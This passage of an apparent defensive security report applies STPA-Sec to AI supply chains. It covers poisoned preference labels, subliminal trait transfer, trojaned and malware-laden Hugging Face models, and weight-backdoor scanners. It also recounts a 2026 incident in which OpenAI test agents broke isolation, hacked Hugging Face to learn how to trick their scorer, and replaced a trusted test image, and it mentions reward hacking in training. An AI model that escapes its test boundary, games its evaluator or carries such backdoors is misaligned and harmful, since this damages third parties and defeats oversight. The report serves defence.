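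Even so, the effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on computer tasks transferred, though both transfers depended heavily on the set-up.

Labels alone can carry a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number lists, and a judge model with a strong preference for one animal chose between them. Training on those choices moved the student's preferences towards that animal. However, the researchers calculated each choice from the judge's internal probabilities, which carry a clearer signal than a written verdict.

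*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result when a judge's scores served directly as rewards. Transfer met the main statistical threshold in 17 of 46 valid set-ups, but the shifts were small. In one set-up, the relative likelihood of "otter" and "beaver" differed by about 5% between students whose judges preferred different animals. No transfer was detected when the judge came from another model family.

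Reading the data is a weak defence against this effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed through paraphrased text almost as strongly when the text contradicted the preference (18 points) as when it was unrelated (19 points). The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking hidden traits in a dataset, but the tests used planted animal preferences, so it is uncertain whether the method would work against a deliberate backdoor.

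### Four controllers and their mistakes

The table applies STPA-Sec to these findings for a hypothetical developer that hires a labelling contractor and employs a quality reviewer to decide which batches to accept. The reward model counts as a controller because its scores direct the training of the language model.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
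| Annotator | Chooses the harmful answer when the prompt contains the trigger | Correct, if the annotator is hostile | None that would change the choice |
| Labelling contractor | Delivers a batch when one person controls several of the accounts that labelled it | Each account belongs to an independent person | Evidence of who works behind each account |
| Quality reviewer | Accepts a batch when nobody has compared labels by annotator and kind of prompt | High average agreement means sound labels | Disagreements grouped by annotator and subject |
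| Reward model | Gives the harmful answer a higher score when the prompt contains the trigger | People prefer harmful answers to such prompts | Correctly labelled comparisons that contain the trigger |

When a language model does the labelling, it replaces the annotator in the table. Its process model can be wrong if someone has altered its instructions or weights. DPO has no reward model, so the last row applies to the training engineer who starts a run on unverified labels.

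In a hypothetical loss scenario, a company trains an assistant for maintenance staff. One person with six accounts at the labeling contractor labels the prompts about a certain pump and always chooses answers that omit disconnecting the power. The contractor delivers the batch because the six accounts agree, and the reviewer accepts it because average agreement is high. The reward model learns the reversed preference, the evaluation has no question about that pump, and the company releases the assistant. A technician follows its advice and gets an electric shock. Unlike SUDO, the trigger here is a question about the pump, which an innocent user would type.

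The contractor may also be the victim of an intruder who changes labels after honest annotators have entered them. At least one labelling contractor has reportedly been breached. In this case, as with the file swapped in the registry, the reviewer's unsafe action is to accept labels that nobody has compared with the originals.

### What each check can detect

**Agreement between annotators.** If three people label every comparison and the majority decides, a lone attacker rarely changes the result. If 5% of the annotators are hostile and the contractor assigns work at random, two or more of them will label the same comparison only 0.7% of the time. But if annotators can choose their tasks, three hostile ones can label the same comparison and show perfect agreement. The dataset that Rando and Tramèr used had no such check, because a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its answers.

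Weighting workers' votes may reduce the effect of poisoned labels. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated careless workers who answered at random and colluding workers who all gave the same answer. A weighted vote withstood both better than a simple majority, with a larger advantage against the colluders. However, the simulated workers answered every task, and real attackers could be more selective.

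**Hidden test items.** Reviewers can mix in comparisons with known answers to catch annotators who don't read the items. An annotator who reversed 5% of labels at random would have a 92% chance of missing at least one of 50 such tests, but one who reversed only labels about a particular pump would miss none unless a test mentioned that pump. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) acknowledges that collusion also weakens this check. Annotators could compare their tasks and work out which items are tests.

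**Audits of individual annotators.** An average agreement score can hide one bad worker. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports that agreement in two batches of 1,000 Reddit posts fell to 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected level of about 0.80. The researchers traced the drop to several prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them, although all had platform approval ratings of at least 98%. They then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority and removed those who agreed less than 25% of the time.

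That threshold catches careless annotators but would miss a selective attacker, because reversing 5% of their labels lowers their own agreement by at most five points. When colluders form the majority on an item, the calculation lowers the honest annotator's agreement instead.

Comparing annotators in pairs gives more information. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), one worker stood out by agreeing unusually rarely with nearly everyone else. The same comparison could reveal a group whose members agree with one another but not with outsiders, if the group labels enough of the same items as honest annotators.

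Relabelling a random sample would do little to reveal a targeted attack. Suppose an attacker uses six accounts to submit nearly all the comparisons about one pump, with the labels reversed. These make up 1% of all labels, and honest people disagree on a quarter of comparisons. A sample of 500 would contain about 125 honest disagreements and five reversed labels. Grouping the disagreements by subject and account would make the attack much easier to see, because the reversed labels would be concentrated in that pump and those six accounts.

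### Constraints on labelling

The most useful constraint is that the contractor must not let annotators choose their own comparisons or rank answers to prompts they wrote. Rando and Tramèr mention separating writing from ranking as a possible improvement. This separation raises the cost of labelling, and it fails if one person runs enough accounts, so the contractor must also verify who is behind each account. The developer could send some comparisons to a second contractor. Colluders would then need people in both companies to keep their labels consistent.

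The quality reviewer's constraint is to accept a batch only after comparing disagreements by annotator and by subject, with independent labels for subjects where a wrong answer could injure someone. The training engineer should run reinforcement learning on prompts that the annotators did not write. This stops a secret trigger word from working, but does not help against a trigger that occurs in ordinary prompts, such as the name of a pump.

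As with web text, the data team should limit how many user ratings it accepts from any one person, although an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. The team should also exclude ratings of answers that the user dictated. A program can find a reply copied from the prompt fairly easily, but may miss one that the user only hinted at.

When a model labels the data, the developer should record its exact version, instructions and base model, and test it for unwanted preferences before using its labels. Using a labelling model from a different family than the model being trained probably reduces hidden transfer of these preferences, but it does not prevent labels that openly favour wrong answers. Human annotators should therefore label a sample of the same comparisons, covering both rare and common subjects.

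## Malicious and trojaned models on public hubs

A developer who builds on a published model depends on data, labels and training chosen by people outside the company. Many of these models come from Hugging Face, the largest public hub, which held about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Anyone with an account can publish a repository, which is a folder that usually contains weights, settings and a description called a model card, and sometimes scripts.

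Downloading a model from a hub carries two dangers, malicious code and trojaned weights, which news reports often treat as one. Trojaned weights lead to H-1, in which a model in use has behaviour that an outsider can switch on. Malicious code leads to a separate hazard, H-2, in which a stranger's program runs on a computer that can reach the company's data or pipeline. A check that prevents one hazard may do nothing to prevent the other.

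### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal details in text. Within weeks, a fake version from the account Open-OSS topped Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake on 7 May, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake's model card was nearly identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but it told users to download the whole repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack began when a user ran the script and did not depend on the weights.

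The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The numbers of genuine downloads and infected computers are unknown.

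In STPA-Sec terms, the fake model's popularity was false feedback to a developer choosing a model. An attacker with enough accounts can produce downloads and likes, which seem to show that many people have tried a model and found it sound. The hub's ranking program probably received false feedback too, since a trending list has to rely on some measure of activity. The fake's high placement would then have attracted real users, whose downloads made it look still more popular.

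A developer who skimmed the script might not have noticed that it fetched malware, because the function that did so had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024) describes earlier impersonation on the hub, including fake accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. One malicious model, falsely attributed to the genetics company 23andMe, had thousands of downloads. Attackers also fake popularity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the security company JFrog found a campaign in late November 2026 whose accounts had given one another about 340,000 GitHub stars.

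### Files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code while a program opens the file, so some attacks need no separate script. Hugging Face began scanning for unsafe code in November 2021, but Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that two malicious pickle models seem to have gone unnoticed there for more than eight months.

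The files were deliberately broken. The scanner reported an error when it reached the break but did not flag the dangerous functions earlier in the file, which would already have run by that point. The hub displayed no warning, even though the error meant the scan was incomplete. Hugging Face later removed the models and improved the scanner.

*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarises a different method, which JFrog found on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model whose settings directed the loading program to attached code, which ran if the user had allowed code from the repository. A second fake had no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

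### Five repositories among 3.27 million

Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five of the 3,273,389 repositories were malicious, with a combined 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title overstates the harm because, as Düzgün acknowledges, the hub counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times. A download also does not mean that the attack worked.

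All five contained models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. The attackers used the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Opening the files did not start the attack.

In three of the repositories, a common phrase in the user's message made the template add a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. In the other two, the template instructed the model to begin each answer with a command that a user might copy and run. That command started a malicious program stored at the end of the model file, in a part that ordinary loading software ignores.

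These template attacks fall between the two dangers. The added instruction works like a triggered backdoor, but it can lead to H-2 as well as H-1, and the attacker does not need to alter the weights. A template is also short and readable, so a person or program can inspect it for suspicious instructions.

Later accounts differ on whether Hugging Face had removed the repositories, mostly because they describe different days. Düzgün listed all five as still online on 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) repeated this on 2 December, still dating it to 27 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a check of the hub on 29 November found all five disabled. The Hong Kong journalist 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that downloads had risen to 2,807 by then.

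Copies remained elsewhere after the malicious files were removed from the hub. KIberblick found one of the files on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where the page showed 173 downloads. The file's SHA-256 hash matched the one in Malspark's report. Companies could also still have copies in their own registries.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that rate describes a single day, when the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported were already offline. It also includes only repositories that Malspark had judged malicious. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI, which counted anything suspicious, had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Neither rate is a good estimate of the chance that a developer downloads something harmful, because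 people choose models by name and popularity, which attackers can exploit.

Malspark's scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for hidden data in the files. Most importantly for H-1, it did not test what the weights do. Malspark's repair tool can rebuild a malicious GGUF file without the hidden data, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. The count of five is therefore not evidence of how common trojaned weights are.

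### Weights that load cleanly

Trojaned weights pass a file scan because no single number in them looks wrong. The same value, such as 0.013, may be harmless in one model and part of a backdoor in another. The harmful behaviour comes from the combined effect of many weights on a particular input, so finding it requires running the model or analysing its weights together.

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonGPT, from 2023. Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, leaving its other answers largely unchanged. The company then uploaded the model under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The attack required no malicious code in the file because the false answer was in the weights.

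More recent backdoors can be harder to notice because they need not change the model's answers. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations. The poisoned conversation in each pair gave a date in 2026 and added one tool call that sent data to an outsider. The user received the same reply either way. Testers would miss the attack if they compared only the replies, or if they recorded every tool call but ran every test with a date in 2025.

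### Scanning the weights

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced a scanner it had developed for backdoors in open language models. The scanner tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from signs that the backdoor can leave in the model. For example, the model may reproduce pieces of the data that taught it the backdoor, or its attention (the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another) may behave unusually around the trigger.

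In the results summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models trained to give a fixed output (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Six other models had a more variable backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of them. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and many open models are now much larger. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to react to similar phrases.

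Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were about 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The rate matters a great deal to a hub. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a million models, the scanner would find about 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged model in 100 would have a backdoor.

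A false alarm does less harm to a company choosing among five models than to a hub, because the company loses only one candidate. According to AI News, the scanner detects backdoors but does not repair them, so the main response to a flagged model is to discard it. This is usually acceptable for a company with alternatives, but a hub that discarded every flagged model would remove thousands of harmless ones. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that only pays to query someone else's model cannot use the scanner.

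*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests another approach, which compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model with those in clean models. The original detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still found all 50 backdoored models in that test. However, it separated clean from backdoored models less clearly in two other model families, and the threshold for one of them came from a single clean model.

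This is a serious limitation for hub models because their publishers often do not disclose the training settings. An unusual but legitimate training run could look like an attack. A company could reduce this problem by fine-tuning several clean models with different settings for comparison, but would have to repeat much of the work for each new model family.

A scanner can also find phrases related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a seven-billion-parameter model that repeated a hostile sentence when a prompt began with a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Such phrases give an investigator a useful lead, but an evaluation team that tried them, saw normal answers and approved the model would have approved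 a backdoored one.

Defenders can also monitor a model's answers in use instead of examining its weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a method that checks whether the meaning of the answers has shifted from a normal baseline. But the evaluation covered only one backdoored model. The method would also probably miss a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, where the harmful part is a tool call and the visible answer does not change.

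### Unsafe control actions

The table applies STPA-Sec to the hub, a developer who downloads from it and the release manager of the company's internal registry.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Promotes a repository as trending when nobody has checked whether its activity is genuine [H-1, H-2] | Many independent users have chosen it | Links between the accounts behind the likes and downloads |
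| Hub | Shows no warning when the scanner stopped before the end of a file [H-2] | The scanner found nothing dangerous | A separate result for incomplete scans |
| Developer | Runs code from a repository when nobody has confirmed who controls the account [H-2] | The name and model card show who published it | Confirmation from the publisher's own website |
| Developer | Starts fine-tuning on downloaded weights when a file scan is the only check on them [H-1] | A clean file contains a safe model | Evidence about the publisher, and tests of the weights |
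| Release manager | Admits a new version when reviewers have checked only an earlier one [H-1, H-2] | Approval of the model covers its updates | A comparison of every file with the reviewed version |
| Release manager | Leaves a version in the registry after the hub has disabled its source [H-1, H-2] | No message means no problem | Notice of the removal, matched to stored copies |

For some of these decisions, the hub has more information than its users, such as when accounts were created and which ones act together. A constraint could require the hub to keep a new repository off the trending list until it has checked for coordinated activity. Account age alone is a weak test. In the game-cheat campaign described by TechRadar, most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, although their 3,501 pages all appeared on one day.

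A company that uses the hub cannot enforce such a rule, so its own constraints should still work if the hub makes a mistake. One such constraint is that *the developer must reach a model through a link on its maker's official website*. This constraint would have led users to the real Privacy Filter, whatever the trending list showed. Hugging Face has also verified the profiles of some large companies since 2022, which helps developers who check the account as well as the model's name.

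The rule is harder to follow for modified models. All five repositories in Malspark's report advertised "uncensored" versions, which often come from someone other than the original developer. Volunteers also publish many compressed versions of well-known models, and most are presumably harmless. A company that needs a GGUF file can avoid trusting another publisher by converting the official weights itself, though this takes some time and expertise.

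The last row of the table describes a problem similar to the missing recall channel between a dataset's makers and its users. A hub can disable a repository in minutes, but a release manager who isn't told may keep a copy for years. The release manager should therefore record the source and hash of each downloaded file, regularly compare them with reports of malicious models, and know which products use each version.

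### Formats, signatures and pinned versions

*The developer must load weights only from formats that cannot run code.* The usual choice is safetensors, which stores the weights and a description of how they are arranged. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects a file if the declared weights do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program as in the GGUF attack. Recent versions of PyTorch also block malicious code in pickle files by default.

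A safe format protects only against attacks that run when the weights file loads. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a separate script, and the fake Llama model could run attached code through its settings. The developer should therefore refuse all code from a repository unless someone has read it. Models in safetensors format can also have a malicious chat template in another file, so a reviewer needs to read that too. The format also doesn't restrict what the weights have learned, so it doesn't protect against H-1.

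*The release manager must admit only files with a valid signature from the expected publisher.* To sign a model, the publisher hashes its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. The check would therefore reveal a change made after signing, even by someone who had broken into the hub. Such a break-in has been a practical concern since the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

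The signature check works only if the company already knows whose key to expect. Open-OSS could have signed its fake with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. The company should get OpenAI's public key from OpenAI or another trusted source rather than from the repository. The signature must also cover the template, settings and scripts, because an attacker could change them undetected if only the weights were signed. Even then, the signature identifies who approved the files but provides little evidence of how the model was trained. Showing that requires a record of build provenance.

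*The developer must download a fixed version and compare its hash with that of the reviewed copy.* A program that downloads the latest version may get different files from one day to the next. Pinning means specifying an exact revision, normally by the identifier the hub gives each change. A matching hash then confirms that the downloaded files are the same as the reviewed ones.

KIberblick points out that a file can be harmful even if its hash shows that it has not changed. For example, the attacker uploaded the two models containing hidden programs on 22 and 24 November. Their templates were harmless at first, and the attacker added the malicious instructions on 26 November. A company that had pinned an earlier revision would not have received those instructions, but its file would already have contained the hidden program.

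Pinning also covers only the files in the repository. The fake Privacy Filter's script got its commands from an outside page, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository. Running unfamiliar models on an isolated computer with no internet access and no stored passwords would have stopped the script from fetching those commands and limited the damage from other malicious code. A pinned version misses later security fixes, so someone has to review updates regularly.

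None of these measures rules out a backdoor that was already in the weights when the genuine publisher signed them. The developer can reduce that risk by choosing publishers who document their training, scanning the weights, and testing the model with varied dates, names and tools. The company should also restrict what the finished product can do. Blocking the agent from sending data to unapproved addresses would prevent the theft in *SilentCall*, even if every scan had missed the backdoor.

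## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A developer who downloads from a model hub also relies on the hub's computers, which store the files and record who published them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of those computers at Hugging Face. The agents obtained credentials and read internal data, but neither company has found that they altered a model that the public could download.

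### From the first notice to the attribution

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the breach. The company runs automated workers that open uploaded datasets, for example to display their first rows. A malicious dataset caused one of these workers to run code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected computers) over a weekend.

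Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

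On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own models. It had been measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. For these tests, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. During the tests, the models acted outside their test environment and reached other organisations' systems.

Two longer reports followed on 26 August, a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page independent analysis (Fortune, 2026). Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, wrote the independent analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

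According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers. They took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters.

### Corrections and a disagreement about motive

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline refined the first notice, which had described two flaws in the dataset processor as ways to run code. The security company Elastic points out that one flaw disclosed files and only the other allowed code to run. According to OpenAI's log, a worker disclosed its secrets about eleven and a half hours before the agents first ran code there. A monitor that looked only for unexpected programs would have missed this first stage.

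*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) traces the later edits to the timeline. Hugging Face clarified that the recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its systems. On 30 July it added that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, which Hugging Face also stopped describing as answer keys, although their names and files suggested a link to benchmark tasks and solutions.

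On 28 July, OpenAI corrected its description of the incident. It had previously called the more capable of the models involved a pre-release model, but now said it was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

The organisations still disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' recorded reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Keeping the solutions off the internet might prevent a repeat if the agents only wanted solutions, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, agents could target any system that might hold information about it.

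Wijk and colleagues had the better evidence on this point, but it has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the extent of the compromise was outside the team's remit. The finding that nobody altered public models therefore rests mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation, in which outside forensic specialists took part.

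### The hub: a dataset that gives commands

Neither company used STPA-Sec. Applied to Hugging Face's account, the method gives this unsafe control action:

*The dataset processor opens an upload on a production worker when the upload may contain instructions that the worker will execute.* [H-2]

As in the fake Privacy Filter attack, the hazard is a stranger's program running inside the company. This dataset did its damage as soon as a worker opened it, because the worker ran part of its input as a command, whereas a poisoned training example does damage only after somebody trains a model on it. Comparing hashes would not have helped, since the file was exactly what its author had uploaded.

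The likely error in the process model is the belief that datasets are passive. According to cloudmagazin (2026), engineers know that automated build and test systems run code, so they limit those systems' permissions and network access. But they tend to see opening a dataset as mere data processing, so they omit these limits.

Hugging Face has not published what its engineers believed, so another scenario is possible. They may have known that a dataset could run code and trusted the worker to contain it. One constraint covers both scenarios: *The dataset processor must open each upload on an isolated worker that holds no production credentials.*

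Hugging Face closed the two flaws that the agents had used, but isolation would also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Isolation makes processing slower and more expensive, and it may break datasets that legitimately need other services to load. A company that opens downloaded datasets on its training computers needs the same isolation rule, because its loading software may have similar flaws.

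The hub also lacked prompt feedback. Its monitoring, which used a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. But one of the announced improvements is that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response. Waiting until Monday is too long when an intruder can gain control of several clusters in 13 hours.

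### The laboratory: a test that reaches other people's systems

In OpenAI's control structure, the agents were the process under test, and the evaluation team chose their tasks, tools and safeguards. The hazard here, H-3, is that a test run affects systems outside its intended boundary. The unsafe control actions below are based on OpenAI's report, but the process models are inferences.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Likely process model | Missing feedback |
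|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Rewards an answer when the agent broke the task's limits to get it [H-3] | A correct answer means that the agent did the task as intended | A review of how the agent reached the answer |
| Evaluation team | Assigns a task when nobody has shown that a solution exists [H-3] | An agent that cannot solve a task will fail harmlessly | A list of tasks that no model has solved |
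| On-call staff | Let a run continue after an alert has linked it to unauthorised activity [H-3] | The activity will stay inside the research network | The agents' recorded reasoning |
| Evaluation team | Resumes testing when nobody has established that the boundary holds [H-3] | Repairing the known flaws has restored isolation | The result of a deliberate attempt to cross the boundary |

The first row shows a development decision that contributed to the breach without any outside attacker. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training for answers they obtained by exploiting the environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The model learned from a reward function that did not match what its developers wanted, as did the braking agent whose reward function left out cyclists.

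Impossible tasks then gave the agents an occasion to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The team could remove them, though Wijk and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Giving agents credit for reporting that a task seems impossible might also help, but some agents would probably give up too early.

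The last two rows concern warnings that OpenAI received before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that an internal service shared by many test runs had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face four days later.

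Some of the feedback existed but didn't reach the right people in a usable form. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning had focused more on coding agents used within the company than on research runs. OpenAI says in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has published a test of that claim.

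OpenAI also reports that, in later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This suggests a lower risk for customers, but a test of maximum hacking ability has to remove some of those safeguards, so the boundary around the test must contain the agents without relying on them.

OpenAI's plan for future tests includes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk runs. OpenAI also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This can be written as the constraint that *the on-call staff must stop a run when they cannot explain an alert within a fixed time*. False alarms will interrupt harmless research, and the rule works only if someone acts on it.

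IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July breach and other incidents. According to the complaint, an agent in a training run left its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, the run continued well past the 30 minutes in the August plan, so a severe alert should stop a run automatically.

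### Connecting the two diagrams

A diagram of the hub alone shows the agents as outside attackers that no constraint can bind. A diagram of both organisations also includes the evaluation team, a controller that can stop the agents because it decides whether the test runs.

The larger diagram also shows a missing channel between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, agents in continuing tests attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored until 20 July. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

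Dubach recommends that whoever runs such a test have a tested way to contact an affected third party. The channel should also work in the other direction. If an outside service could recognise a laboratory's test traffic and report it to someone with authority to stop the run, it would not have to wait for the laboratory to notice.

### What the agents reached

The table separates the agents' confirmed actions from consequences that the two companies looked for and did not find.

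| Part of the pipeline | What the agents did | What the companies found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets on the hub | Accessed five that appeared to be linked to the benchmark | No other customer content accessed |
| Hugging Face's private source code | Downloaded four repositories, changed one and proposed a merge | The change never entered a release |
| Public models, datasets and packages | Gained some write permissions within Hugging Face | No evidence of altered models or datasets; packages clean |
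| OpenAI's test environment | Replaced a trusted test image (a packaged software environment) in an internal store | No evidence that any test used the replacement |

Hugging Face checked its packages and images and found them clean. For models and datasets, it reported only that it had seen no sign of tampering, which is a weaker finding because it depends on how complete the company's records are. The July timeline supports the view that nothing was tampered with, since Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change or package that had shipped. But tampering was a real risk because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* points out, the agents could reach the systems that manage the company's source code.

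Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. His statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report unless "critical" excludes production credentials and private source code.

The replaced test image could also have corrupted the laboratory's pipeline. If a test had used the image, the agent would have controlled the program it was supposed to break into, and the evaluation team would have received a passing score for a task the agent had not done.

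### If someone had changed published weights

Suppose that on 11 July an intruder with Hugging Face's credentials had replaced the weights of a popular model with a trojaned version. Neither company reports that the agents tried this. Developers who downloaded the model could have had these signals:

- a different hash, if they had recorded the hash of an earlier copy outside the hub;
- a failed signature check, if the publisher signed its weights and they already had its public key;
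- a new entry in the model's revision history, if the intruder used the normal upload process, though someone with direct access to the storage might leave no entry;
- Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Users of the model would have lacked other signs of tampering. As with any trojaned weights, ordinary test scores could have stayed normal, and a malware scan would have found nothing. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's documentation urges care even though the company scans repositories for malware. Someone downloading the model for the first time would have had no earlier hash to compare, and a company that got its copy from a supplier might not have known that the notice applied to it.

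The hash and the signature help only if someone prepared them before the breach. Publishers can list the hashes of their models on their own websites, where an intruder at the hub cannot change them. After a breach, the hub can publish a list of every file that changed while the intruder had access, provided the intruder has not altered the records.

A release manager could also hold newly changed weights for a week before admitting them to the registry. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July and the public notice appeared five days later, so a company with this rule would have heard about the breach before using anything downloaded in that time. The wait would delay urgent fixes and would be too short if a hub took a month to discover an intrusion.

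## Compromised packages in training infrastructure

A company that checks its data, labels and starting weights still trains with software that other people wrote. Programmers share Python code in packages, mostly through the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. A training engineer might choose 20 packages for tasks such as reading data, running calculations on several processors and saving checkpoints. Each depends on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so a job can easily use hundreds of packages that nobody at the company chose.

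A package normally has the same permissions as the program that uses it. Python cannot, for example, let a logging package record error curves while preventing it from reading the dataset. A malicious package in a training job could copy or change the data, replace a checkpoint, edit the code for the next run, or read the passwords and keys that the job uses to reach storage. The keys may be the most useful to an attacker because they can work from other computers and keep working after the company removes the package.

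The immediate hazard is H-2, a stranger's program running inside the company. H-1, a backdoored model in use, arises only if the attacker then changes the data, code or weights and the company releases the result.

### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

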